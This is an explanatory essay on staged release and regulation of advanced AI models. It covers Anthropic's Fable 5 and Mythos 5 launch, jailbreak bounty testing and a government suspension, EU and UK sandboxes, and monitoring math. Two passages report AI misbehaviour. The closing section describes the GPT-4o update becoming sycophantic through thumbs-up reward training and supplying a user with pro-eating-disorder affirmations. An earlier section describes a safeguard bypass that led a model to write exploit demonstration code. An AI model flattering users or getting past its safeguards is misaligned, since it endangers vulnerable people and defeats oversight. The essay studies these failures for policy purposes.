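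The evidence that the safeguards would resist attack came from hired and volunteer testers. Anthropic offered rewards to outsiders who could find a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past the safeguards for a wide range of harmful tasks. Nobody found one in more than 1,000 hours of testing. By the 3/n limit, 1,000 hours without a success cannot rule out a rate of one success in about 330 hours. At that rate, 2,000 people testing for five hours each after release would find about 30 universal jailbreaks. Some hours of testing are also more productive than others. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief initial period.

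Anthropic aimed to make universal jailbreaks slow and expensive enough to find that it could detect and stop them before anyone used them widely. It did not say that its safeguards were unbreakable. It therefore began keeping all traffic to its Mythos-class models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers who had previously been able to avoid this. The case for release depended partly on how well the company would monitor the model afterwards.

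### Nineteen days offline

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and working at Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern.

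Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the directive to a report by researchers at Amazon, which is a Glasswing partner and sells Anthropic's models. The researchers had found a way to make Fable identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic repeated the work with other models. Several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration.

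If those results are right, the bypass gave attackers nothing they could not get elsewhere. Officials may still have taken it as a sign that a broader bypass could be found, and three days of public use was too short a period to rule that out. Without knowing the government's reasons, outsiders cannot tell whether it had evidence that Anthropic lacked.

Anthropic objected that if one narrow bypass justified a recall, no developer could release a new model, because every safeguard in the industry has such weaknesses. A rule against all bypasses would be impossible to meet with present technology, but it would not be circular, because no amount of use would help anyone meet it.

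The government approved Mythos 5 for a group of American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable returned the next day with a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but interrupts harmless programming work more often than before. That success rate is little evidence of how well the classifier would block other techniques. Anthropic says the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, describes the settlement as a fragile truce.

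The episode also revealed that developers and governments had no agreed way to judge how bad a jailbreak is. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, Anthropic has started to draft a scale with four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, including weaker models;
- how many different harmful tasks it works for;
- how much skill and effort it takes to turn it into an attack;
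- how easily other people can find it.

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion. The criteria are sensible, even though a company has an interest in a scale that makes its own incident look minor. If developers and officials had agreed on them before June, they could have argued about a score instead of whether any bypass at all was acceptable.

### Executive Order 14409

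The government was already setting up a more orderly process when the shutdown came. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, gave agencies 60 days to develop the classified cyber benchmarks that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses to designate "covered frontier models".

Under the White House order's voluntary framework, developers can ask whether a model still in development is likely to be covered. They can also help officials choose the trusted partners who get a covered model after the government has had access for up to 30 days. Elsewhere, the order lists rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among the operators that might benefit from such models.

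Because the order disclaims any power to require a licence, a participating developer may release its model after the 30 days, whatever the testers have found. This avoids a circular legal requirement, but it gives the testers no formal power to stop a release.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises the case for the order. Early access may let agencies find a model's weaknesses, or ways to abuse it, before its public release. Agencies also know about enemy methods and secret networks that a company cannot test against. Thirty days is roughly the time the European code of practice considers appropriate for most evaluations of systemic risk. Against the order, the Service notes that important developers could decline to take part, that the criteria could be too narrow or the review too short, and that a government store of sensitive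 details about models would attract spies.

The criteria concern only cyber capabilities, so they would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei wants mandatory testing that also includes biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch errors. It also criticises the lack of published criteria for choosing trusted partners. Its author, Mingyan Liu, proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors and having the government's standards institute publish the criteria for partners. The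 research centres have the advantage of not depending on AI companies for money. But they work under contract to the Defense Department, which the NSA belongs to, so they would be more independent of the developers than of the agency they were checking.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, considers the arrangement "a licensing system in disguise". It says that nobody outside knows what made Fable too dangerous to sell in June but safe enough in July. Even the Food and Drug Administration, whose methods Cato dislikes, has to give technical reasons that a company can challenge, whereas Anthropic had to negotiate in private.

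Cato is right about the missing standards, but its conclusion that companies will face retaliation if they refuse the voluntary tests goes beyond the evidence. Anthropic had worked with the government on testing Fable before the launch, and the government shut the model down anyway. That suggests that passing the tests gives a developer no protection. The order's disclaimer applies only to the section on frontier models and leaves export control law unchanged. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the directive an escalation in the use of those controls and advises developers to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality.

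### Narrower filters and verified professionals

After Fable's return, Anthropic used evidence from deployment to make some safeguards less strict. It had launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked. On 7 August it introduced a more precise classifier, which passed about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model in Anthropic's tests. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) says waiting for a precise filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Fable still does not answer questions about virology, toxicology or molecular design that could serve both medicine and weapons.

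Starting with a broad filter and narrowing it later is probably the year's most useful method. Its one important weakness is that the evidence from users is lopsided. A nurse will complain if the filter blocks a question about a blood test, but nobody will complain about getting forbidden help with a pathogen. Deployment therefore produces much more evidence for relaxing a filter than for tightening it, unless the developer keeps paying people to attack it.

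On 21 August, Anthropic added a stage in which customers get results from Claude Mythos 5 but cannot give it instructions. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that a business can have the model scan code the business owns and receive a list of flaws with suggested repairs. The user cannot ask for an attack program. A list of flaws would still help someone who had stolen the code, but this arrangement gives users much less of the model's capability than direct access does.

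Direct access for a wider group of professionals followed on 6 October. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers:

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Maximum users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Investigating incidents, analysing malicious software, checking vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit |
| Red Team | Authorised attacks on an organisation's systems to find weaknesses | Organisations | 75 |
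| Specialized | The same for critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations | 25 |

Individuals must show a government identity document. Organisations seeking the upper tiers must confirm that they run background checks and control the devices their staff use. Anthropic reviews applications for the top tier together with the US government, and existing Glasswing members move into that tier. High demand for the Red Team tier has pushed reviews past their two-week target.

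These checks establish who someone is and where they work, but not what they will do with the model, and a thief could take over an approved account. The limits on users and the continued storage of data reduce the harm that one bad access decision can do and give Anthropic a chance to notice it.

In November, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 to the public. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a version of the same model that only organisations in Anthropic's verification programmes can use. Later that month, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models to improve safety, as Eadicicco reported. This pause is separate from the training delay that Amodei announced in an essay on 30 November. That essay followed one in September that called for AI development to slow down (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

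The pause in releases only partly recreates the loop. Fable 5.2 is still on sale, so its filters still face real attacks, and Anthropic can learn from these before it releases something stronger. But as with the trial on Opus 4.7, attackers may not try their hardest until a more valuable model is available. Anthropic will also have to decide how much improvement is enough, the same judgement it made so quickly in June.

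### Attackers who wait and effects that need a crowd

A stage without incidents is weak evidence of safety if likely attackers are absent or hiding their intentions. Vetted partners will not try to defraud anyone, and an attacker who plans ahead has good reason to behave well until everyone has access, like the dishonest payments agent that leaves small sums alone. A developer can try to draw such people out by paying for jailbreaks, as Anthropic has done since July through HackerOne, a platform where researchers report security flaws. This works only on people who value the reward more than what they could gain by using the jailbreak.

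Small groups also cannot show effects that depend on how many people use a model. A school's teachers can keep setting essays as homework if 1% of pupils have a model that writes excellent essays, but not if 80% do. A trial with a few hundred pupils spread over many schools would not reveal this effect, however long it lasted and however well the pupils behaved.

Project Glasswing revealed one wider effect early, the overload of open-source maintainers, because 50 organisations with a very capable model were enough to cause this. Most social effects appear only with far more users, so a developer can find them only by releasing the model widely and watching.

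### Weights that nobody can recall

Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 within hours because the model ran on computers that it or its cloud partners controlled. Nobody can switch off a model whose weights are public. Anyone who has downloaded the file can copy it and run it offline, whatever the developer or a court later decides. If the developer finds a dangerous flaw, it can publish a repaired version, but people who want the flaw will keep the old one.

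If a model's weights will eventually be published, the earlier stages of release provide less evidence than they seem to. While the developer hosts the model, the developer's filters, account checks and stored records protect the public. Publishing the weights removes these protections, so a good record from the hosted stages doesn't apply to the published model. Evidence about the model itself, such as the results of OpenAI's attempts to make gpt-oss dangerous before releasing it, remains valid at least for a while. Theft of the weights removes the same protections, but without anyone having decided that the model is ready.

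A developer that intends to publish a model's weights can still benefit somewhat from staged access. It could host the model for six months, let defenders use it to find software flaws, and publish the weights once most users have installed the fixes. This helps protect against cyberattacks, but it does much less against biological weapons, because defenders can't patch the human body as they can software.

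### Rivals who catch up

Stages take time, and defenders lose their head start once another developer releases an equally capable model without safeguards. In early June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months. With the conventional 90 days for each repair, six months allows two rounds of finding and fixing flaws, or fewer once users' delays in installing updates are included.

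A slow release can therefore leave some defenders worse off. Anthropic thinks that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals will probably need the most advanced cyber tools, but Glasswing had only about 200 members after its June expansion. If a rival had released a similar model that month, attackers everywhere would have had it, while most defenders would have had no time to prepare. But a quick public release also lets rivals train on the model's answers, which is why Fable's classifiers screen for distillation as well as attacks.

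The November pause faces the same difficulty. American developers are close to one another and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, according to the passage by Amodei that StanislavKrym reproduces. If no other company pauses, the public will probably get similar capabilities from someone else within months. OpenAI ran into this problem with GPT-2 in August 2019, when two recent graduates published their own version of the full-size model about three months before OpenAI released the original.

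## Regulatory sandboxes and conditional approval

Anthropic mostly decided for itself when its Mythos models were ready for a wider group of users. A drug company can't do that because it works under approval regulation. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines this as a regime in which a regulator requires a firm to test a product before going further, then uses the data to decide how much of the next step to allow.

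Approval regulation combines compulsory tests with a veto, while the voluntary reviews under Executive Order 14409 have neither. According to Carpenter and Ezell, the combination gives firms a reason to test more, because the regulator usually wants stronger evidence than the firm does. It also gives a profitable firm a reason to behave well, since its future income depends on getting the next product approved.

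### How drug trials avoid the loop

Nobody can fully establish that a drug is safe for people until people take it. If the law let people take only approved drugs, no new drug could be approved. Drug regulators avoid this loop by giving permission to test separately from permission to sell.

A company first tests a drug on animals. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must then allow human trials to begin. Phase I typically tests for basic toxicity in 20 to 100 healthy volunteers. Phase II tests safety and effectiveness in up to a few hundred patients, and Phase III does the same in up to about 3,000. The company can apply to sell the drug only after these trials.

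If 50 volunteers take a drug without a serious reaction, the 3/n limit rules out a reaction rate above about 6%. That is far too weak a standard for a medicine on sale, but it can help justify a trial with 300 patients. A trial of 3,000 patients without a reaction rules out only rates above one in 1,000. If two million people later take the drug, 2,000 of them could suffer a reaction that the trials missed. Regulators accept this remaining risk because the drug has shown a benefit, and they often order further studies after approval.

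### Why AI models fit the scheme badly

Carpenter and Ezell list several conditions that let this system work for drugs and that advanced AI does not yet meet. A molecule stays the same, so researchers can combine the experiences of thousands of patients who took it. But a developer or customer can change an AI model's behaviour with further training or new tools, and it is often unclear when the result counts as a new product.

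Drug regulators also know most of what to look for. They have decades of data on liver damage, for instance, and established ways to estimate its probability. Testers of AI models first have to imagine many of the possible harms. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to the period before the 2008 crisis, when financial institutions' stress tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

The most important difference is that a small trial can contain most of the harm from a drug but may not contain the harm from an AI model. Any harm from a drug given to 100 volunteers falls mostly on those volunteers, who agreed to take part. One of 100 people with access to an AI model could use it to attack a million others. Unlike a failed drug, a failed model can also be dangerous in storage, because someone could steal it and run it. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether a regulator would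 need to approve large training runs as well as releases.

Approval regulation for AI may be possible, and it could develop gradually, as American drug law did. That law began in 1906 with the power to inspect products and remove them from the market. Review before sale came in the 1930s, and proof of effectiveness became compulsory in 1962. But regulators learned partly from disasters, which would be a poor way to learn about a technology whose worst failures might be irreversible.

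Depp, in *Certified Uncertain*, an essay for the advocacy group Committee for Justice, opposes an "FDA for AI" altogether. He argues that people learn much of what they need to know about AI safety only through use, so a licensing system would cut that learning short. This is a good objection to a single approval decision before any use, but it is weaker against phased trials, which exist to produce that kind of knowledge. Depp also worries that big companies can afford compulsory tests more easily than startups, and this problem applies to phased trials too.

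### Testing on real people under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act uses a weaker form of control. For most high-risk uses, such as deciding on loans or screening job applicants, suppliers carry out the conformity assessment themselves, so no regulator has to approve the system before they sell it.

This could still have created a loop if suppliers had been forbidden to try an unassessed system on real people, but the Act allows such trials in two ways.

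In a regulatory sandbox, a company develops and tests its system under a plan agreed with a national authority. A company that follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith will not face administrative fines for breaking the Act, though it must still compensate anyone it harms. Leaving the sandbox does not amount to approval, but the authority writes a final report that the company can use as evidence in its conformity assessment.

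Outside a sandbox, a company can test certain high-risk systems in real-world conditions for up to six months, which may be extended by another six. It must submit a plan to the authority, normally get the informed consent of the people involved, and be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions.

These limits suit some products better than others. A six-month test of the loan program in the earlier example could not show how many borrowers were still paying after twelve months, unless the bank kept tracking the loans after the test ended. The bank could easily reverse a refusal, but not a loan the borrower had already spent.

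The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed many of the relevant dates. The current dates below come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026.

| Rule | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for high-risk uses such as lending and hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
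| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products such as toys and lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| At least one working sandbox in every member state | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |

The Omnibus also widens access to sandboxes and creates one at EU level, according to CADE's *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union*. But if a country opens its sandbox on the last permitted day, lenders and recruiters will have only four months to learn from it before their duties begin. Countries can start sooner, as Spain did when it set up a pilot sandbox by decree in 2023.

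### The standards loop

The Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, which gives engineers little guidance. The details are supposed to come from harmonised standards, technical documents written by the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. A company that follows them is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements.

This arrangement can become circular because companies want to see the standards before they spend money on compliance, while the people writing the standards need to know which methods of compliance work. If each side waits for the other, neither gets the information it needs.

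The loop is not strict, because standards are voluntary. A company can show compliance directly from the text of the Act, though it bears more risk that an authority will disagree. The Commission can write common specifications if the standards bodies fail to produce standards. Standards writers can also borrow from standards for older products. The lack of standards matters most for some biometric systems, whose suppliers may assess their own products only if they apply harmonised standards in full. Otherwise an outside body must assess them.

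Missing standards were one of the official reasons for the postponement. The Council of the EU cites their "delayed preparation" in the recitals to the Omnibus, and the European Parliament's research service also mentions the slow establishment of national governance. The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and a later one in August 2025. By October 2026, they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management for organisations that supply AI systems.

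Whether a lack of experience delayed the standards is much less clear. Both deadlines passed before any company had to comply with the high-risk rules, so the drafters had no record of compliance to study. Other industries also have decades of experience with quality management, which may be why that standard came first. But the schedule was very tight in any case, because the final text of the Act appeared in July 2024, only nine months before the first deadline. The loop probably made the standards harder to write, but the evidence does not show that it was the main cause of the delay.

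The Commission originally proposed linking the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of standards or other support tools, with a final date after which the duties would apply anyway. This would have spared companies from complying without guidance. It would also have given companies that help write the standards a reason to work slowly. The adopted version sets fixed dates, which removes that incentive, but the duties may start before the standards are ready.

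*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) calls the changes more cosmetic than real and says Brussels has only given itself more time. That time could help break the loop if companies and authorities use it to test compliance methods and publish what they learn. Outsiders also need to see how the standards bodies use that experience. *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, November 2026) reported a request to the Commission for more openness about the standards bodies' work.

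Standards for general-purpose models are further behind. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested harmonised standards for them. It points developers to a code of practice instead, but following the code does not create the same legal presumption of compliance as following a harmonised standard.

### Inside the AI Airlock

Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has run a sandbox for medical AI since 2024. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025) describes a first round with about 40 applicants. The agency chose five, one of which did not finish because the organisation became insolvent. The second round had 51 applicants and seven entrants, according to the *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026).

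The pilot investigated four questions, each with a different product:

- Philips examined whether a language model could produce useful artificial radiology reports, and whether another model could judge their quality.
- AutoMedica tested whether a medical question-answering system would invent fewer facts if it consulted official guidelines.
- OncoFlow looked for ways to explain an AI system's suggestions to cancer specialists.
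- Newton's Tree monitored AI tools in hospitals for declining performance and for doctors who trusted them too much.

AutoMedica asked 436 medical questions. The system that consulted guidelines invented no information, while a baseline model invented information 23 times. This is a large improvement, but by the 3/n limit the better system's true rate of invention could still be as high as about one answer in 145. Newton's Tree reviewed 180 reports at two hospitals and found a pattern of over-reliance at one of them. Fatigue, time pressure and inexperience contributed to it, and testing the software alone would not have revealed any of these factors.

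Philips also encountered a circular problem with using one language model to judge another's work. The two models may share the same errors, and MHRA warned that this "circularity" could reinforce mistakes instead of catching them. Human experts would have to check the judging model before anyone could rely on it.

The second round focused on keeping products within their intended purpose, measuring the performance of AI diagnostic tests, and managing updates. Three entrants tested their products in several settings, and the other four took part only in expert workshops.

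One of the three was TORTUS, which turns conversations between doctors and patients into clinical notes. Such a tool may need stricter regulation if it starts to influence diagnosis. In real-world use, about 39% of its notes showed signs of going beyond its intended purpose when guardrails were inactive, compared with 20% when they were active. One guardrail, designed to stop users from manipulating the system, had worked well in virtual tests but made no significant difference in real use because doctors rarely tried to manipulate it.

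Another entrant, Octopath, looks for dividing cells in tissue images. It found 32% more than pathologists did, and molecular staining suggested that many of the extra cells were really dividing. A conventional test that treated the pathologists' count as correct would have marked these as errors. When a system may be better than the experts who check it, the regulator needs something other than their judgment to test it against.

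Neither report mentions an approval that resulted from the Airlock. When MHRA announced the entrants, it said that selection was not regulatory approval. During the pilot, its team did not review the companies' technical files or see the datasets used for testing. MHRA's *How the AI Airlock is charting a path for regulating AI* (2025) describes the results as only a "snapshot" of the work companies must do to validate their products.

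The Airlock also exposed patients to very little risk. In the pilot's hospital tests, doctors did not use the AI's output to make decisions about patients. In the second round, "real-world testing" meant using retrospective or synthetic data. Britain's financial regulator, by contrast, runs a sandbox in which companies can try products on real consumers. The MHRA's approach cannot show whether patients would recover sooner or suffer more mistakes if doctors acted on the AI's output.

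The Airlock has been more useful for the standards loop, because it lets MHRA study actual products before writing guidance. Its recommendations cover matters such as how to recognise a significant change and how to check that human oversight still works after doctors come to trust a tool. But an independent evaluation of the second round found that participants most wanted the programme to produce clearer guidance. The Airlock now has funding for another three years, and MHRA says turning its findings into lasting rules will be a defining challenge.

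### Approving changes in advance

Medical software often improves after approval. A regulator that reviews every update will delay useful fixes, but if it reviews none, the product in use may soon be very different from the one it approved. The FDA deals with this through predetermined change control plans, which Congress authorised in December 2022.

A manufacturer includes the plan in its original application. The plan describes the changes it expects to make, how it will make and test each one, and the likely effects on benefits and risks. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application as long as it follows the agreed method. Any other significant change still needs review.

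Suppose a company sells software that looks for skin cancer but has few pictures of dark skin to train it on. Its plan could allow it to retrain the software once it has 5,000 more such pictures. It could release the new version only if, on pictures kept out of training, that version found more cancers on dark skin than the old one did and no fewer on light skin. The regulator would have approved this test before anyone knew the result.

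If an update plan allows each version to miss one percentage point more cancers than the previous one, ten updates could reduce the detection rate from 95% to 85% without violating the plan. Comparing every update with the version the regulator originally approved would prevent this decline.

The Airlock's second round tested similar plans. One entrant was Safe Summarisation, an NHS tool that drafts summaries for patients leaving hospital. Its plan covered changes to prompts, reference data, the underlying language model and the monitoring system. The measures used to monitor the tool, such as how often it invented facts, also determined whether an update could go ahead. DeepX, a skin cancer tool, showed that a plan must cover more than software, because the risk changes if a hospital stops asking doctors to confirm the tool's results, even though the model stays the same.

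Britain is preparing to put such plans into law, and MHRA (2026) published draft regulations in May. Latham & Watkins' *MHRA publishes draft amendment to the UK medical devices regulations* explains that an approved body (an organisation authorised to assess medical devices) would have to accept a plan before the manufacturer used it. These rules would not cover the lowest-risk class of devices or most diagnostic tests. The EU AI Act has a comparable rule for systems that continue to learn. Changes that the supplier specified at the first conformity assessment do not require a new assessment.

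Change control plans work only for changes that someone can describe beforehand. A skin cancer tool has one purpose, so its maker can say what a better version would do. The maker of a general-purpose model often discovers new abilities after training it, and no regulator could have approved a test for an ability that nobody expected. A plan could still cover smaller changes, such as adjusting a safety filter.

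### Conditions that companies never meet

A regulator can also approve a product on incomplete evidence and require the rest later. Since 1992, the FDA has done this through accelerated approval for drugs that treat serious illnesses. Proving that a cancer drug helps people live longer can take years, so the FDA may accept a surrogate endpoint, such as shrinking tumours, which researchers can measure sooner. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to show that patients benefit.

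Many confirmatory trials finish late. The US health department's inspector general reported in *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval Raise Concerns* (2022) that 104 applications with accelerated approval had incomplete confirmatory trials, and that 35 of these had at least one trial past its original planned completion date.

Even finished trials often fail to show a benefit. *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) followed 46 approved uses of cancer drugs for more than five years. Confirmatory trials showed that patients lived longer or better for only 20 of these uses. Yet the FDA had given regular approval to 29, so at least nine received it without such proof. Companies had withdrawn another ten, and seven remained unresolved.

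Some failures are expected, because the scheme deliberately gives dying patients access to drugs that might not work. The greater problem is that a drug can stay on sale for years after its trial fails. The FDA approved Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, in 2011. A large trial found in 2019 that it did not work, but the FDA did not withdraw its approval until April 2023.

Once a drug is on sale, the company has less to gain from a trial that might end its income from the drug, and patients have less reason to join a trial in which they might get a placebo. Other studies ordered after approval are also delayed. Carpenter and Ezell cite research on new drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that after five years companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further studies. Those commitments were not limited to drugs given accelerated approval.

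In 2022, Congress let the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before the agency grants accelerated approval, and made it faster to withdraw that approval. An AI regulator could similarly check that a developer has started collecting the promised data before allowing a wider release. That permission could expire on a fixed date unless the developer delivers the results.

AI developers could usually collect such data faster than drug companies, because a popular service produces millions of conversations a day. They could also avoid a required study more easily, by retiring the model and selling its successor before the study is finished. The requirement should therefore pass to the successor unless the developer shows that the study's question no longer matters.

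### When early release is worth the risk

Economists have used mathematical models to work out when a limited release makes people better off. Consider a product that, if everyone uses it, is equally likely to be worth $100 million to society or to cost it $300 million. Releasing it to everyone would lose $100 million on average. A trial with 1% of users would cost only $3 million if the product were harmful, and society could then stop the release. If the product were good, it could be released to everyone. Starting with a trial would therefore gain $48.5 million on average, ignoring the cost of delay.

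The result holds only if the harm grows in proportion to the number of users and becomes visible during the trial. It does not hold if a single user could cause the full $300 million in damage, or if the harm appears only when most people use the product, as in the earlier example of school essays.

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) studies developers who choose how novel to make their algorithms, where more novel algorithms have more uncertain effects on other people. It finds that neither compulsory testing nor regulatory approval is enough to achieve the best outcome for society. Developers still have a reason to make their algorithms too novel, because other people bear part of the harm. Liability would correct this if companies could pay for all the damage they cause, but they cannot pay more than their assets. Combining liability with compulsory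 tests comes close to the best outcome when tests are cheap, partly because the tests can stop an algorithm before the damage exceeds what the company can pay.

Early limited release therefore looks best in their model when a trial is cheap and informative and the developer pays for the harm it causes. As Depp notes, the US Supreme Court held in *Riegel v. Medtronic* that the FDA's premarket approval of a medical device barred state-law claims against its approved design and labelling. A similar rule for AI would let developers run trials while removing much of their liability for harm.

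In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) finds that the best pace of adoption depends on how regulators learn about harms. If they learn as time passes, waiting is attractive. If they learn only from use, faster adoption is generally better because it reveals problems sooner. The case for faster adoption is stronger when society can reverse it.

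Suppose a flaw causes harm once in a million conversations. A service with 100,000 conversations a day will reveal it after about ten days on average, while one with 1,000 a day will take nearly three years. Either way, the first harm comes after about a million conversations, so the smaller service delays the benefits without preventing that harm. But if engineers need 30 days to repair the flaw, the larger service will cause about three more harms in the meantime, while the smaller one has only a 3% chance of causing another. Faster adoption therefore makes sense only if the developer can also respond quickly.

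*Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) considers a regulator that cannot see what a developer is learning about a technology's harms and benefits. The developer keeps deciding whether to continue as it learns more. The regulator wants a rule that performs as well as possible in the worst case, whatever the developer learns.

The best rule resembles a sandbox with a hard cap on development. Below the cap, the regulator does not tax further development, so the developer stays as responsive as possible to new information. At the cap, development stops, even if the developer reports good news. Without a suitable limit, a series of slightly encouraging results could lead the developer to continue long after society would have wanted it to stop, and the losses could grow without bound.

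In this model, early limited activity is worthwhile when the regulator can enforce a cap, even though it cannot judge the developer's private evidence. The cap could be a limit on the number of robotaxis or users, but it has to be low enough that society can survive whatever happens below it. A few dozen cars would probably meet that condition for a robotaxi company, while even one user could be too many for a model that might help one person start an epidemic.

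## Monitoring after release and the power to withdraw

A cap on use limits harm only if somebody notices the failures that occur while use is under the cap. Staged release and conditional approval have the same weakness, because they accept less evidence before release in exchange for a promise to monitor the system afterwards. This exchange is fair only if people can notice failures before they do much harm, trace them to the system, and reverse most of the damage by withdrawing it.

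| Kind of failure | Visible? | Traceable? | Noticed early? | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary errors, such as faulty code | Usually | Usually | Usually | Mostly, because users can redo the work |
| Slow psychological harm | Often only to family or doctors | Rarely, because it has many possible causes | No | Only for people not yet harmed |
| Misuse by experts | Rarely, because the user hides it | Only if the records survive | Only if a filter flags it | The developer can close the account, but the user keeps the knowledge |
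| A single catastrophe | Yes | Perhaps | No | No |

Monitoring works well for most ordinary errors. If a program crashes, the user complains and the developer can correct the model. A false answer that sounds right is harder to catch, because someone who believes it has no reason to complain.

Slow psychological harm is difficult to trace. Suppose 500 million people use a chatbot, and one in 1,000 of them, or 500,000 people, would have a mental health crisis in a given month without it. If the chatbot raises that rate by 1%, another 5,000 people will have a crisis, but no doctor can tell which ones, and an ordinary seasonal change could hide the whole increase.

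No one complains about expert misuse, so the developer has to find it in its own records. Anthropic stores conversations for 30 days. If a plot comes to light after three months, the evidence may be gone unless something flagged it at the time.

Monitoring helps prevent catastrophes only if smaller incidents come first and someone acts on them, as California did when it barred Waymo from freeways after near misses. Someone must also still be able to switch the system off, which isn't possible for models with public weights.

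### How much harm comes before the alarm

Suppose an assistant gives harmful advice in one of every million conversations, and people have 50 million conversations with it a day. That makes 50 cases a day. If users report one case in ten, the developer receives five reports a day. An alarm that goes off at 20 total reports will take four days, by which time there will have been about 200 cases.

The number of cases before the alarm is the number of reports needed divided by the share of cases that people report, here 20/0.1, or about 200. This number does not depend on how common the failure is. If the failure were ten times rarer, the alarm would take 40 days, but about 200 cases would still occur first.

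| Share of cases reported | Days until the alarm | Cases by then | Total harm at $100 a case | Total harm at $1 million a case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.8 | 40 | $4,000 | $40 million |
| 1 in 10 | 4 | 200 | $20,000 | $200 million |
| 1 in 100 | 40 | 2,000 | $200,000 | $2 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 400 | 20,000 | $2 million | $20 billion |

For such a widely used service, 200 cases are acceptable if each one wastes someone's afternoon, and even 20,000 may be tolerable. But 200 is far too many if each case is a serious injury. The developer could then set the alarm at a single report, which would come after about ten cases and five hours on average. Staff would also have to investigate mistaken reports, but that burden is small compared with an injury. Even one case is too many for a failure that could kill thousands of people at once.

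Delays add to these totals. If people take three months to realise that the advice has harmed them, another 4,500 cases will occur before their reports arrive. Releasing the assistant to only 1% of users at first would cut these extra cases to 45.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because the update made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) gives an unusually candid account of the tests before release.

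The new version generally did well on OpenAI's standard sets of test questions, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether an update could go out measured sycophancy, even though the company had discussed the risk for some time and its published rules for the model discouraged it. OpenAI chose to rely on its measurements despite the testers' unease.

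The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One rewarded the model during training for answers that got a thumbs-up from users. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The A/B test also relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, so a model that had learned to please users would do well in it because of that fault.

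OpenAI began the rollout on 24 April and completed it the next day, and users soon complained. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, one person who pretended to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger and dizziness, and it supplied them. OpenAI itself said the update validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions, which it could do quickly, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that free users had the old version back by Tuesday 29 April and that paying users would follow later that day. The withdrawal was complete about five days after the rollout began. ChatGPT had 500 million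 weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

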